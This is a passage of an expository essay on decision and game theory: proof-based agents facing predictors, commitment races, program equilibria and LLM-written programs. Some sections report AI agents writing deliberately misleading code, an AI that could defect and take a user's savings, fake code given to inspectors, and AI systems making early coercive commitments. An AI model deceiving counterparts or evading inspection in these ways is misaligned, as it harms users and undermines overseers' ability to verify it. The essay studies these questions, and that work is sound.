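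### Two searches for a proof

Vladimir Slepnev formalized Drescher's problem in 2011. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares a version very similar to his with one in which the agent does well. In both versions, the agent and the predictor are programs that search for proofs.

One program uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and proves that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about numbers is true. PA can't even prove that ZFC is free of contradictions.

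The agent does the following:

1. Look for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, and take that action if there is one.
2. Otherwise do the same for $1,000,000, then for $1,000, then for $0.
3. If no proof turns up, take both boxes.

The predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes both. If it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, it fills the opaque box. Otherwise, it leaves the opaque box empty.

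| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's axioms | ZFC | PA |
| Agent's search | Proofs up to length N | Proofs of any length |
| Predictor's axioms | PA | ZFC |
| Predictor's search | Proofs of any length | Proofs up to length N |
| Agent takes | One box | Both boxes |
| Agent gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the agent trusts the predictor, the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the longer search. The agent's search has a limit, so it must stop, and a list of its steps amounts to a proof in PA of what the agent does. The predictor will eventually find such a proof. The agent can't follow the predictor's search to the end, but it can prove that the predictor will find a proof of whatever the agent does and, because PA is sound, won't find a proof of any other action. So the agent has a short proof that the opaque box is full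 if and only if it takes one box.

It follows that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent won't find a proof that taking both leads to $1,001,000. If it found one, it would take both, the predictor would leave the opaque box empty, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the agent takes one box and gets the $1,000,000.

When the agent simulates the predictor, the agent has the longer search and the predictor has the stronger axioms. The predictor is now the program certain to stop, so the agent can trace its steps and prove what is in the opaque box. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If it is empty, the best result the agent can prove is $1,000, from taking both. The agent therefore takes both boxes either way. The predictor can't trace the agent's search, but it can prove this in a few steps, so it leaves the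 opaque box empty.

The agent that gets the million knows how the box's contents depend on its choice, while the agent that gets $1,000 knows only what the box contains.

A commenter on the post suggests that taking both boxes might be right here. The usual argument for taking one box assumes a reliable predictor, and the losing agent has no guarantee of that because it can't prove that ZFC is consistent. The commenter still finds the agent's reasoning worrying. The agent proves that taking one box would lead to $0, but doesn't prove that it would lead to $1,000,000. It takes both boxes, so both statements are about a choice it doesn't make, yet it relies on the one it can prove.

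The objection partly applies to this example, because the agent has too much computing power and also no reason to trust the predictor. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) gives a version that avoids the objection. In it, the agent and the predictor both use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. With enough time, a logical inductor learns to trust stronger sets of axioms. An agent that runs for longer than the predictor can therefore trust the predictor and still calculate the prediction before choosing.

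### A predictor with a time limit

A predictor could also simulate the agent instead of looking for proofs, though the simulation has to end at some point. *When to take one box, when to take two* points out that simulating a human agent is far beyond current technology, but simulating an AI system on a standard digital computer is easy because the predictor can copy its exact state.

In the limited predictor problem, the predictor simulates the agent for N steps. The predictor fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box within that time, and leaves it empty if the simulated agent takes both or has not decided. The agent therefore has to choose one box within N steps for the opaque box to be filled.

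An agent that takes one box without thinking gets the million easily, but an agent that acts only on proofs may take too long, even if N is enormous. Suppose N has 1,000 binary digits and is algorithmically random, meaning that no description of it is much shorter than the number itself. The predictor's code has to contain N, so it is at least about 1,000 bits long. A proof about what the predictor does has to quote that code, so the proof is at least as long. An agent that tries every proof in order of length has to check about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates before it reaches one that long. The simulation runs for only N steps, which is fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so it stops before the agent finds the proof.

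The same happens with any random N. The proof is longer than log₂ N bits, and the search for it takes more than N steps.

A large N doesn't cause this problem if its definition is short. For example, 10^(10^(10^10)) takes only a few symbols to write, so a proof about a predictor with that limit can be short. The time the agent needs depends on the proof's length L, not on the size of N, and in one design it grows roughly like 10^(10^L). With a proof of 10,000 symbols, the agent would finish well before that limit. The agent also has to keep track of its own running time so that it can prove the simulation will reach its choice.

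### When it pays to be hard to predict

In the limited predictor problem, the agent's payoff depends on what it chooses and how long it thinks. Wei Dai's *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* describes a similar problem from 2010, in which the predictor simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and the agent then has 10²⁰⁰ steps to decide. An agent that uses all 10²⁰⁰ steps finds the opaque box empty.

Dai also describes a problem that rewards being hard to predict. The agent chooses one of a million boxes. The predictor has used 10¹⁰⁰ computing steps, and every shortcut he could find, to predict which one the agent will choose, and has put $1 million in every other box. The agent has 10¹⁰⁰ + 10⁵⁰ steps, slightly more than the predictor had, but it doesn't have his source code, so it can't calculate his prediction and avoid that box.

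If the agent had a random device whose output the predictor couldn't foresee, it would get the money 999,999 times in a million. By Scriven's formula, calculating the prediction would be worth only $1 more on average than choosing randomly. But an ordinary program has no such device. If all the boxes look equally good and the program breaks the tie by taking the first, the predictor will foresee that. The program would do better to choose using a calculation that takes over 10¹⁰⁰ steps and has no shortcut.

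The more boxes there are, the less likely a guess is to be right. In Scriven's example, a country has to guess which of two cities an enemy will attack. If it puts all its missile defences in one city, they stop 75% of attacks there, or 37.5% of attacks overall. If the enemy extends its list to five cities, the overall figure falls to 15%. An agent can therefore make itself harder to predict by adding options, even if the new ones are slightly worse.

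Dai concludes that the environment can respond to many properties of a decision besides its result. The original version of UDT compares only results, so it doesn't evaluate whether a slower or less predictable way of reaching the same choice would lead to a better outcome.

### Deciding before knowing too much

An agent that can simulate the predictor could still take one box if it decided before finding out what the box contains. In the proof-search version, it would have to prove that the box will be full if it takes one box, and act on this before proving what the box contains. It could also find out the contents and ignore them, since knowing them does no harm in itself. But the agents in the proof-search cases act on the best result they can prove, and they are not programmed to stop early or ignore a proof.

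In UDT2, which Dai proposed in 2011, the agent chooses which program to become and when to become it. From time to time, it pauses to consider what would happen if it became a given program now. It can also keep thinking and reconsider later. In Drescher's problem, it could become a program that takes one box while the predictor can still foresee the change. Against the limited predictor, it could stop thinking in time. With a million boxes, it could become a program whose choice is hard to calculate.

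Dai thinks UDT2 solves all of these problems but doesn't give the details. Dai also says it isn't clear how to state the theory precisely, and later expressed dissatisfaction with it. UDT2 depends on a part of the agent that estimates the consequences of each possible change, and these estimates have to be good before the agent has done much thinking.

Demski gives a more precise procedure. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time f(n), such as log n, and uses its rough beliefs to choose a policy:

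p* = the p for which the expected payoff is highest, according to the beliefs at time f(n).

The policy p* specifies how to use the much better beliefs that the agent will have at time n. The agent then keeps thinking until time n and follows p*.

Suppose the predictor runs for time g(n), which is much longer than f(n) but shorter than n. He can work out which policy the agent has chosen, but not everything it will later calculate. The agent can therefore gain by choosing a policy of taking only one box, even though it can later calculate his prediction. If he fills the box whenever he thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take only one box, the agent can do so slightly more than 95% of the time and average almost $1,000,050. If he instead puts in money in proportion to that probability, the agent does best by taking only one box every time.

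This works only if f(n) is neither too short nor too long. If the agent chooses its policy too early, its beliefs are close to nonsense and it may choose a foolish policy. If it waits too long, it already knows the prediction, or the predictor can't foresee its choice. Demski calls the method a dirty trick and offers no principle for choosing f. In one of his examples, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which is a burden to the agent but better than not existing. To handle this case, the agent has to choose its policy before it has worked out that it exists.

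In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo suggests adding an even earlier stage that decides how to use the early one. Martín Soto replies that extra stages protect the agent from learning too much but also let very crude beliefs influence its choice. He argues that no general solution is possible, because an agent would have to know in advance which information it should ignore. This seems right for an agent that might meet any predictor, but one that knows roughly how long its predictors can think could still choose a reasonable f.

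Demski also describes Troll Bridge, a case that early policy selection probably can't solve at any speed. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying put. The agent occasionally tries a random policy to learn what happens. If it crosses while doing this, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Crossing for any other reason is safe.

Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only when choosing at random, so crossing would lead to 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if "crossing leads to 0" is provable, then it is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. The agent therefore concludes that crossing leads to 0 and does not cross, although it could have crossed safely. Choosing its policy earlier only delays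 when it finds the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted in a comment that it works.

### Agents that can't model their predictors

All of these repairs rely on the agent having reasonable beliefs about a predictor that may be as complicated as the agent. Vanessa Kosoy, in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, points out that an agent can't even have a perfect model of itself. An ordinary Bayesian agent is guaranteed to learn well only if one of its hypotheses is true or nearly true, but a world that contains the agent and its predictor may not fit any hypothesis the agent can hold.

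Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to deal with this. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the distributions themselves, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges each policy by the distribution in the set that gives that policy the worst result, as in the repair to CDT for the Adversarial Offer. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis assigns such a set to each policy, so it can describe a predictor that responds to the agent's policy.

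One way to describe a perfect predictor to such an agent is to treat any outcome in which the predictor is wrong as infinitely good. The worst case is then always one in which the predictor is right. That case pays $1,000,000 if the agent takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one box. An EDT agent who believes that the predictor is never wrong also takes one box, though the two approaches can differ in other problems.

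Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 1. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, he fills the box with probability

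q = p(2α − 1) + 1 − α.

The agent's average payoff is 10q + (1 − p). Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the payoff by 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when the accuracy α is above 0.55. In the simulations, the agent always took one box above this accuracy and both boxes below it.

This is weak evidence that the approach can handle predictors in general. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and its worst-case rule played no role. EDT gives the same threshold of 0.55 and behaves the same way in this experiment, although Aryal and colleagues say that it takes one box for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems.

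Their other experiments compare the worst-case rule with ordinary Bayesian choice. The agent chose repeatedly between two options, and in risky worlds the option that usually gave a higher reward could also cause a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were risky typically fell about 610 short of the best possible result, while the infra-Bayesian agent fell about 10 short. When only 1% were risky and the Bayesian agent knew this, it fell 0.4 short and the infra-Bayesian agent fell about 40 short.

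Aryal and colleagues didn't test an agent that can simulate its predictor, but infra-Bayesian reasoning suggests how one might succeed in repeated play. The agent could learn that the opaque box is full whenever it takes one box and runs no calculation too demanding for the predictor to follow. This partial hypothesis guarantees it $1,000,000. The agent might also learn exactly how the prediction depends on its own internal state, but it still wouldn't know what that state will be, so this second hypothesis guarantees only $1,000. The agent would therefore act on the first, avoiding demanding calculations and taking one box. To learn this, it needs many rounds and has to care enough about later ones. An agent that meets such a predictor only once would have to get the same knowledge some other way, perhaps by practising on simpler versions of the problem beforehand.

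## Commitment when both sides model each other

An agent that stops calculating before it works out what its predictor has done gives up an option in order to get better terms. In 1960, Thomas Schelling described other ways to gain by giving up options. In Chicken, for example, if one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other can avoid a crash only by swerving. If both drivers know this, each has a reason to throw out the wheel first.

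### What a commitment needs

As Huck and Müller (1998) note in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Schelling pointed out that a commitment is useful only if it is irreversible and the other side reliably learns of it. It also has to come before the other side fixes its own move.

In the ten-dollar game, a responder who wants $4 can fail in three ways. If she can take back her commitment to refuse less than $4, a proposer who knows this offers $1 and she accepts. If her commitment is binding but he doesn't know about it, he offers $1 and both get nothing. The same happens if he knows about it but has already bound himself to offer $1.

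### A commitment seen through a little noise

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the follower's view of the leader's move is slightly unreliable. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example. The names of the moves here are new, and the leader's payoff comes first.

| | She yields | She stands firm |
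| --- | --- | --- |
| He plays bold | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| He plays modest | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If they choose at the same time, he earns 1 more by choosing modest than by choosing bold, whatever she does. She expects him to choose modest and stands firm, so both get 4. If he can commit to bold and she sees that he has, she yields, and he gets 5 while she gets 2.

Suppose she gets a report of his move that is right 99% of the time. If she is certain he will play bold, she treats any report of "modest" as an error and yields anyway. But then he can play modest and get 6, so she was wrong to be certain. If she is certain he will play modest, she stands firm whatever the report shows, and modest is his best response. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

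Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this depends on ignoring mixed strategies. The example also has an equilibrium in which he plays bold 99% of the time. In that equilibrium, she yields whenever the report shows bold and about 49% of the time when it shows modest.

A report of "modest" is then equally likely to be a true report of a rare modest move or a false report of a bold one. Yielding and standing firm therefore both earn her 2.5, so she is willing to randomise. Playing bold instead of modest raises the chance that she yields from about 49.5% to 99.5%. This increase is worth 1 to him, exactly what he gives up by not playing modest. He averages about 4.99, almost as much as with a perfectly visible commitment.

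Turocy finds that such an equilibrium exists as long as the report is at least 75% accurate. Below that, playing bold can't raise the chance of yielding by 50 percentage points, even if the follower always believes the report. In a third equilibrium, the leader plays bold only 1% of the time, so the players still need a way to reach the one he prefers. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory for choosing among equilibria that selects the leader's preferred one. More generally, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) show in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, in games without special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the noiseless game always approximately survives small noise.

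Huck and Müller tested this with 120 economics students in a game with the same structure. Each leader played five rounds against five different followers. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group played bold.

| Round | Perfect report | 99% accurate | 90% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

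Bold play became more common in the two noisy groups, although Bagwell's prediction implies that it should have disappeared. In the last round with 99% accuracy, 18 of the 19 bold leaders were paired with a follower who yielded. More noise did make leaders hesitate at first. The decline in bold play in the group with perfect reports is harder to explain, and Huck and Müller attribute it mainly to boredom, though they also mention fairness.

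Observation costs can undermine the leader's advantage from commitment as much as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the leader, the payoffs in many standard games are the same as if she couldn't observe him. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check, so the leader has no reason to keep his commitment. The advantage returns in models where players sometimes make mistakes. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) also finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the advantage in contests where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy.

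### A commitment that comes too late

In Counterfactual Blackmail, an agent that follows CDT would commit to refusing if it could do so before the researcher stole its code. In Retro Blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein let the agent rewrite itself only after the theft, but before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher has to predict from the agent's original code whether the agent will rewrite itself.

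An agent that would rewrite itself to refuse is safe, because the researcher can predict the rewrite from the original code. But a CDT agent doesn't rewrite itself, because the researcher's prediction depends on the old code, which nothing the agent does now can change. If the prediction is that the agent will pay, the virus is coming anyway, and a rewritten agent would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of this would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

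An agent following FDT reasons that the researcher's model of it is given the same question and will produce the same answer. The agent therefore rewrites itself, and the researcher leaves the agent alone.

The limit applies to any CDT agent that can improve itself. At any given time, it would adopt a policy that does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins later, but it has no reason to adopt one that does well in problems that have already begun. For example, it would bind itself to cooperate with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma before being copied, but not afterwards. Anyone who has its original code can place it in a problem that began when they obtained the code.

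A CDT agent might still rewrite itself if it thought it could be the researcher's simulation. Suppose it assigns this probability q and cares about the real agent's money. If it is the simulation, rewriting itself saves $100 million. If it is real and the researcher expects payment, rewriting itself costs $50 million. Rewriting is then better on average if q is above one third. If the researcher predicts by reading the code without running it, the agent doesn't have this reason to rewrite itself.

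### Racing to commit first

In Retro Blackmail, only one side models the other. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that model each other and care only about the consequences of their actions. Such an agent threatens anyone who is likely to give in, and gives in to any credible threat unless doing so would hurt its reputation too much. It doesn't care how the threat came about, so it concedes when it learns of the other side's commitment. It does better if the other side learns of its commitment first.

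For Kokotajlo, which agent commits first depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on clock time. An agent that commits today can still come second if it has already worked out what the other will do next year.

The demand game shows what can go wrong if each player can either commit to demanding $9 without looking at the other, or look first and respond. Suppose they split the money evenly if neither commits.

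| | She commits to $9 | She looks first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He commits to $9 | $0, $0 | $9, $1 |
| He looks first | $1, $9 | $5, $5 |

This is Chicken again. If he expects her to look first, he gains $4 by committing, and she can reason the same way. If both commit, neither can back down and both get nothing.

In the only equilibrium where both players behave alike, each commits with probability 0.8. They clash 64% of the time and average only $1.80 each, compared with $5 if both had looked first. Higher stakes make them commit less often. If a clash cost each of them $100, each would commit about 4% of the time and average about $4.85. But to find these probabilities, a player has to think about the other's incentives, and a player gains an advantage in the race by committing before doing much of that thinking.

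Kokotajlo mainly worries that advanced AI systems could make such commitments soon after being built. An AI that can rewrite its code could bind itself more firmly and credibly than people usually can. He contrasts this with a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately couldn't commit to it. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one and doesn't claim that disaster is likely.

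### Would sensible agents see it coming?

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might make commitments that could ruin them both. He expects them to weigh the value of further thought against the advantage of committing early, and he argues that this advantage pushes them to commit sooner than would be best for them as a group. They might therefore be less wise when they commit than they later become.

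Anthony DiGiovanni took up the same dispute in a 2023 post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He distinguishes the policy that is best given what an agent knows when choosing it from the policy that turns out to be best. Conflict is always wasteful in hindsight, because some agreement would have left both sides better off, but both sides may still have chosen well given what they knew.

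Suppose each player in the demand game thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will give way to a firm demand, and a 20% chance that the other will insist on $5. Demanding $9 is then worth $7.20 on average and demanding $5 is worth $5, so both demand $9 and get nothing. Both calculated correctly from a mistaken belief about the other. More intelligence would prevent the clash only if it gave them better information about each other before they committed, or a better way of committing. The objection is therefore strongest for agents that can easily get accurate information about each other, and weak for agents that have to commit before they meet.

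### Ways out of the race

An updateless agent doesn't give in just because it has learned of a threat. But Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so it is also a way of entering the race. Martín Soto argues that updatelessness doesn't remove the problem. In the last example, two updateless agents with the same mistaken early belief would both demand $9. If they wait until their beliefs are better, they may learn something that makes them concede. UDT2 lets an agent choose when to fix its policy, but the agent still faces the same trade-off.

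A player could instead make a revocable commitment. Suppose she demands $9 but backs down if she finds that he has committed too. If both players back down, they split the money evenly. She gets $9 from someone who looks first, $5 from someone whose demand is also revocable, and $1 from someone whose demand is firm, so she never does worse than if she had looked first. But a firm demand would get her $9 from a player with a revocable one. The choice between firm and revocable demands therefore has the same payoffs as the choice between committing and looking first in the table above, and the players still race to commit firmly.

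She could also bind herself now to insist on whatever share she later concludes is fair, without letting his commitments affect that conclusion. This gives her time to think without making her easier to exploit. It works if he foresees it and lowers his demand. If he has already committed to demanding $9, and she later concludes that $5 each is fair, both get nothing.

She can refuse to reward early commitment with this policy or with the simpler one of never conceding to a demand someone made before learning about her. Both require her to care about how a threat came about, which Kokotajlo's agents don't. If other players expect such refusals, they gain nothing by rushing to commit. But the players also have to agree on which demands are excessive.

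Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but define it using different rules for fair division. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

The rules can give quite different divisions. Suppose he and she are dividing 10 hours on a machine. He could use all 10, but she has work for only 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him 6⅔ hours and her 3⅓, which is two thirds of what each could use. If she insists on the Nash solution and he insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each will think they are being fair and see the other as a bully, but their demands will add up to 11⅔ hours, more than the 10 available.

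She can limit the damage by randomising, like the program that accepted a demand of $9 just over half the time. If she accepts his demand slightly less than three quarters of the time, he averages just under 5 hours, so he gains nothing by asking for more than she thinks is fair. She averages about 2½ hours, whereas she would get none if she always refused. This works only if she thinks of it before committing to a harsher policy.

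### Programs that read each other

All of these remedies would work better if each side's commitment could depend on the other's, which is essential in the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in that game, because a player who commits to cooperating gives the other a better opportunity to defect.

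Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. The simplest cooperative program is now known as CliqueBot:

1. Compare the other program's code with this program's own code.
2. Cooperate if they are identical, and otherwise defect.

With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee described the same program in the 1980s.

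CliqueBot cooperates only with programs identical to itself, which also cooperate, so no program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. Its weakness is that it defects against almost everyone. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that two versions of CliqueBot that encode programs differently would defect against each other. Adding a list of acceptable partners helps only with partners the programmer already knows about.

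Code comparison also doesn't settle which agreement the players reach. Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows that programs can sustain any outcome that the players could produce by choosing their moves independently and that gives each player at least what they can guarantee on their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1. Suppose her program always cooperates with his, his cooperates with hers only 40% of the time, and both defect against any other program. He averages 4.2 and she averages 1.2. She has no reason to switch, because she would then get at most 1.

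If he can publish his program before she writes hers, he can choose these terms, just as an extorter would. If they simultaneously publish programs written for different agreements, neither program recognises the other and both players get 1. Mutual transparency makes cooperation possible, but it may also lead the players to race to publish first.

### Cooperation by proof or simulation

Barasz and colleagues design programs that can cooperate without having identical code. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as FairBot's axioms are sound, no program can defect against it while it cooperates.

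It may seem that two FairBots would wait for each other forever, or that both might just as well defect. Löb's theorem, which produced the trouble at Troll Bridge, settles the matter in favour of cooperation:

1. Suppose there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Each would then find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate.
3. The axioms therefore imply that if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true.
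4. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is provable. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

A version that searches only proofs up to some length also works if the limit is high enough. The two FairBots can use different programming languages, and even different axioms if the axioms share a suitable core.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gets it 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It needs slightly stronger axioms for the second proof, because otherwise it couldn't cooperate with itself. The table shows what each program on the left gets against each opponent.

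| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Barasz and colleagues call a program "unexploitable" if it never cooperates while its opponent defects. This is a narrower meaning of "exploit" than the one used so far. All the conditional programs in the table are unexploitable, but each still scores only 1 against some opponent that can cooperate with another program. Barasz and colleagues tried to define a sense in which one such program could be the best possible, but found several obstacles.

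Programs that rely on Löb's theorem reach mutual cooperation rather than mutual defection only because their author decided to have them look for proofs of cooperation. In the demand game, one program might look for a proof that the other will accept $1, while the other looks for a proof that the first will accept $5, and neither would find one. The players would have to agree on a division when they wrote their programs, so proof-based commitment doesn't remove the bargaining problem.

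Proof searches can also be very slow. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), by Caspar Oesterheld, proposes a faster program based on simulation. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately, and otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but each has a probability ε of cooperating immediately and ending the chain. Every earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation. If ε is 5%, the chain averages about 20 programs.

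This program can be exploited slightly. Against one that always defects, it cooperates 5% of the time and averages 0.95, while the defector averages 1.2. The defector would get 3 by cooperating, so it has little reason to defect. Adding players causes a bigger problem. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that with three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so their number grows without limit when ε is small. Even with two players, Oesterheld's programs can't produce all the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

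### When one side can pay to look

Programs that read each other are equally transparent, but often only one side can inspect the other, and inspection takes resources. Kovařík and colleagues analyse an example in which Alice can pay $7,000 to find out whether a company's AI will cooperate or take her savings. The company gets $25,000 if the AI cooperates and $150,000 if Alice trusts it without checking and it takes her savings.

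In the equilibrium that benefits both, Alice checks five times in six. If the AI defects, the company gets $150,000 the one time in six that she doesn't check and nothing otherwise. That averages $25,000, the same as it gets from cooperation. The AI defects 7% of the time. Alice would lose $100,000 to a defecting AI if she didn't check, so checking saves her $7,000 on average, which equals the cost of a check.

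A cheaper check makes the AI defect less often but doesn't change how often Alice checks. If the check cost $1,000, she would still check five times in six, and the AI would defect only 1% of the time. Above $20,000, checking is no longer worthwhile and this equilibrium disappears. At any positive price, another equilibrium exists in which the company plans to cheat and Alice walks away without checking. So Alice may not trust the AI even when she can afford to verify it. This bad equilibrium disappears if someone pays her to check.

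A player who can simulate the other may regret it. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which player A can choose to simulate player B. Payoffs are listed with A's first.

| | She plays Left | She plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| He plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for her whatever he does, so he plays Down and gets 2 while she gets 1. If she knows that he will simulate her, she plays Right, he responds with Up, and she gets 2 while he gets 1. She has exploited his ability to predict her, as the human did in the demand game. If simulating is free, the original equilibrium still exists, but it is no longer stable against small mistakes. If someone pays him to simulate, it disappears. In games like Chicken, paying one player to simulate removes the equilibrium that favours that player.

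Easy simulation can also prevent a project that would benefit both sides. In another of their examples, two partners could earn 100 each from a business, and one of them would keep the profits in a password-protected account. If the other partner could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She would expect this and refuse to start the business.

Simulation may help Alice in two ways, according to work by Chen and colleagues cited in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. Screening uses a test to identify which AIs would behave well, while disciplining makes an AI behave better because it might be tested. Both depend on Alice testing the program she will actually deal with, and Kovařík and colleagues warn that the company could give her fake code or change the code afterwards.

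### Revealing information on conditions

Even if players can see each other's commitments, private information may prevent a good deal. A player who reveals hers risks having it used against her. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a solution in which a program reveals its private information only if the other program will use it in an agreed way.

In the ten-dollar game where 80% of responders had a $1 threshold and the rest had a $4 threshold, a proposer who couldn't tell them apart offered everyone $1 and averaged $7.20. If the high-threshold responders can prove their threshold, but only to a proposer whose program will then offer them $5, the proposer's average rises to $8.20. Those responders get $5 instead of nothing, and the others still get $1.

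If the two kinds of responder are equally common, however, the proposer would have offered everyone $4 without disclosure. With conditional disclosure, he offers $5 to those who prove that they have a high threshold and $1 to those who don't, and his average payoff rises from $6 to $7. Responders with the low threshold lose $3 each, although they revealed nothing, because their failure to disclose identifies them.

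The $5 offer is also arbitrary, since in the first population a proposer would do better with disclosure than without it even if he had to offer the high-threshold responders $9. The two sides still have to settle on an amount, and either could try to commit first. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also points out that DiGiovanni and Clifton's method requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

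### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, research on such games mostly analysed programs written by people. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read and write programs for these games.

They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on strategies that involve chance.

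This is a prediction of one response, not of a policy. A strategy that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move behave identically over ten cooperative rounds, but only the first lets an opponent defect forever without consequences. A model could therefore predict such responses very well and still fail to identify which opponents it could exploit.

In the second experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played each other in ten matches of ten rounds. After each match, the agents could read each other's last program and write a new one. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff. Others were also told either to avoid deception and exploitation or to deceive where it helped.

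All three kinds of agent did best against the cooperative agents, but the other two kinds exploited them only moderately. The deceptive agents tried exploitation most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote misleading code, but they did not do much better than their opponents. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the agents' tactics, so the figures for deception are less certain than the payoffs.

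The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match. After that, the agents relied more on adapting between matches, and in the prisoner's dilemma they moved towards simple programs that reciprocate. The agents could have made their moves depend on each other's code, as in a program equilibrium, but they mostly used conditional cooperation that also works without reading code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread in a population where more successful agents become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on its starting mixture. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, agents that maximised their own payoff always took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria.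 But the calculation compares only three sets of instructions given to one 2025 model, so some other program might have done better against the winners.
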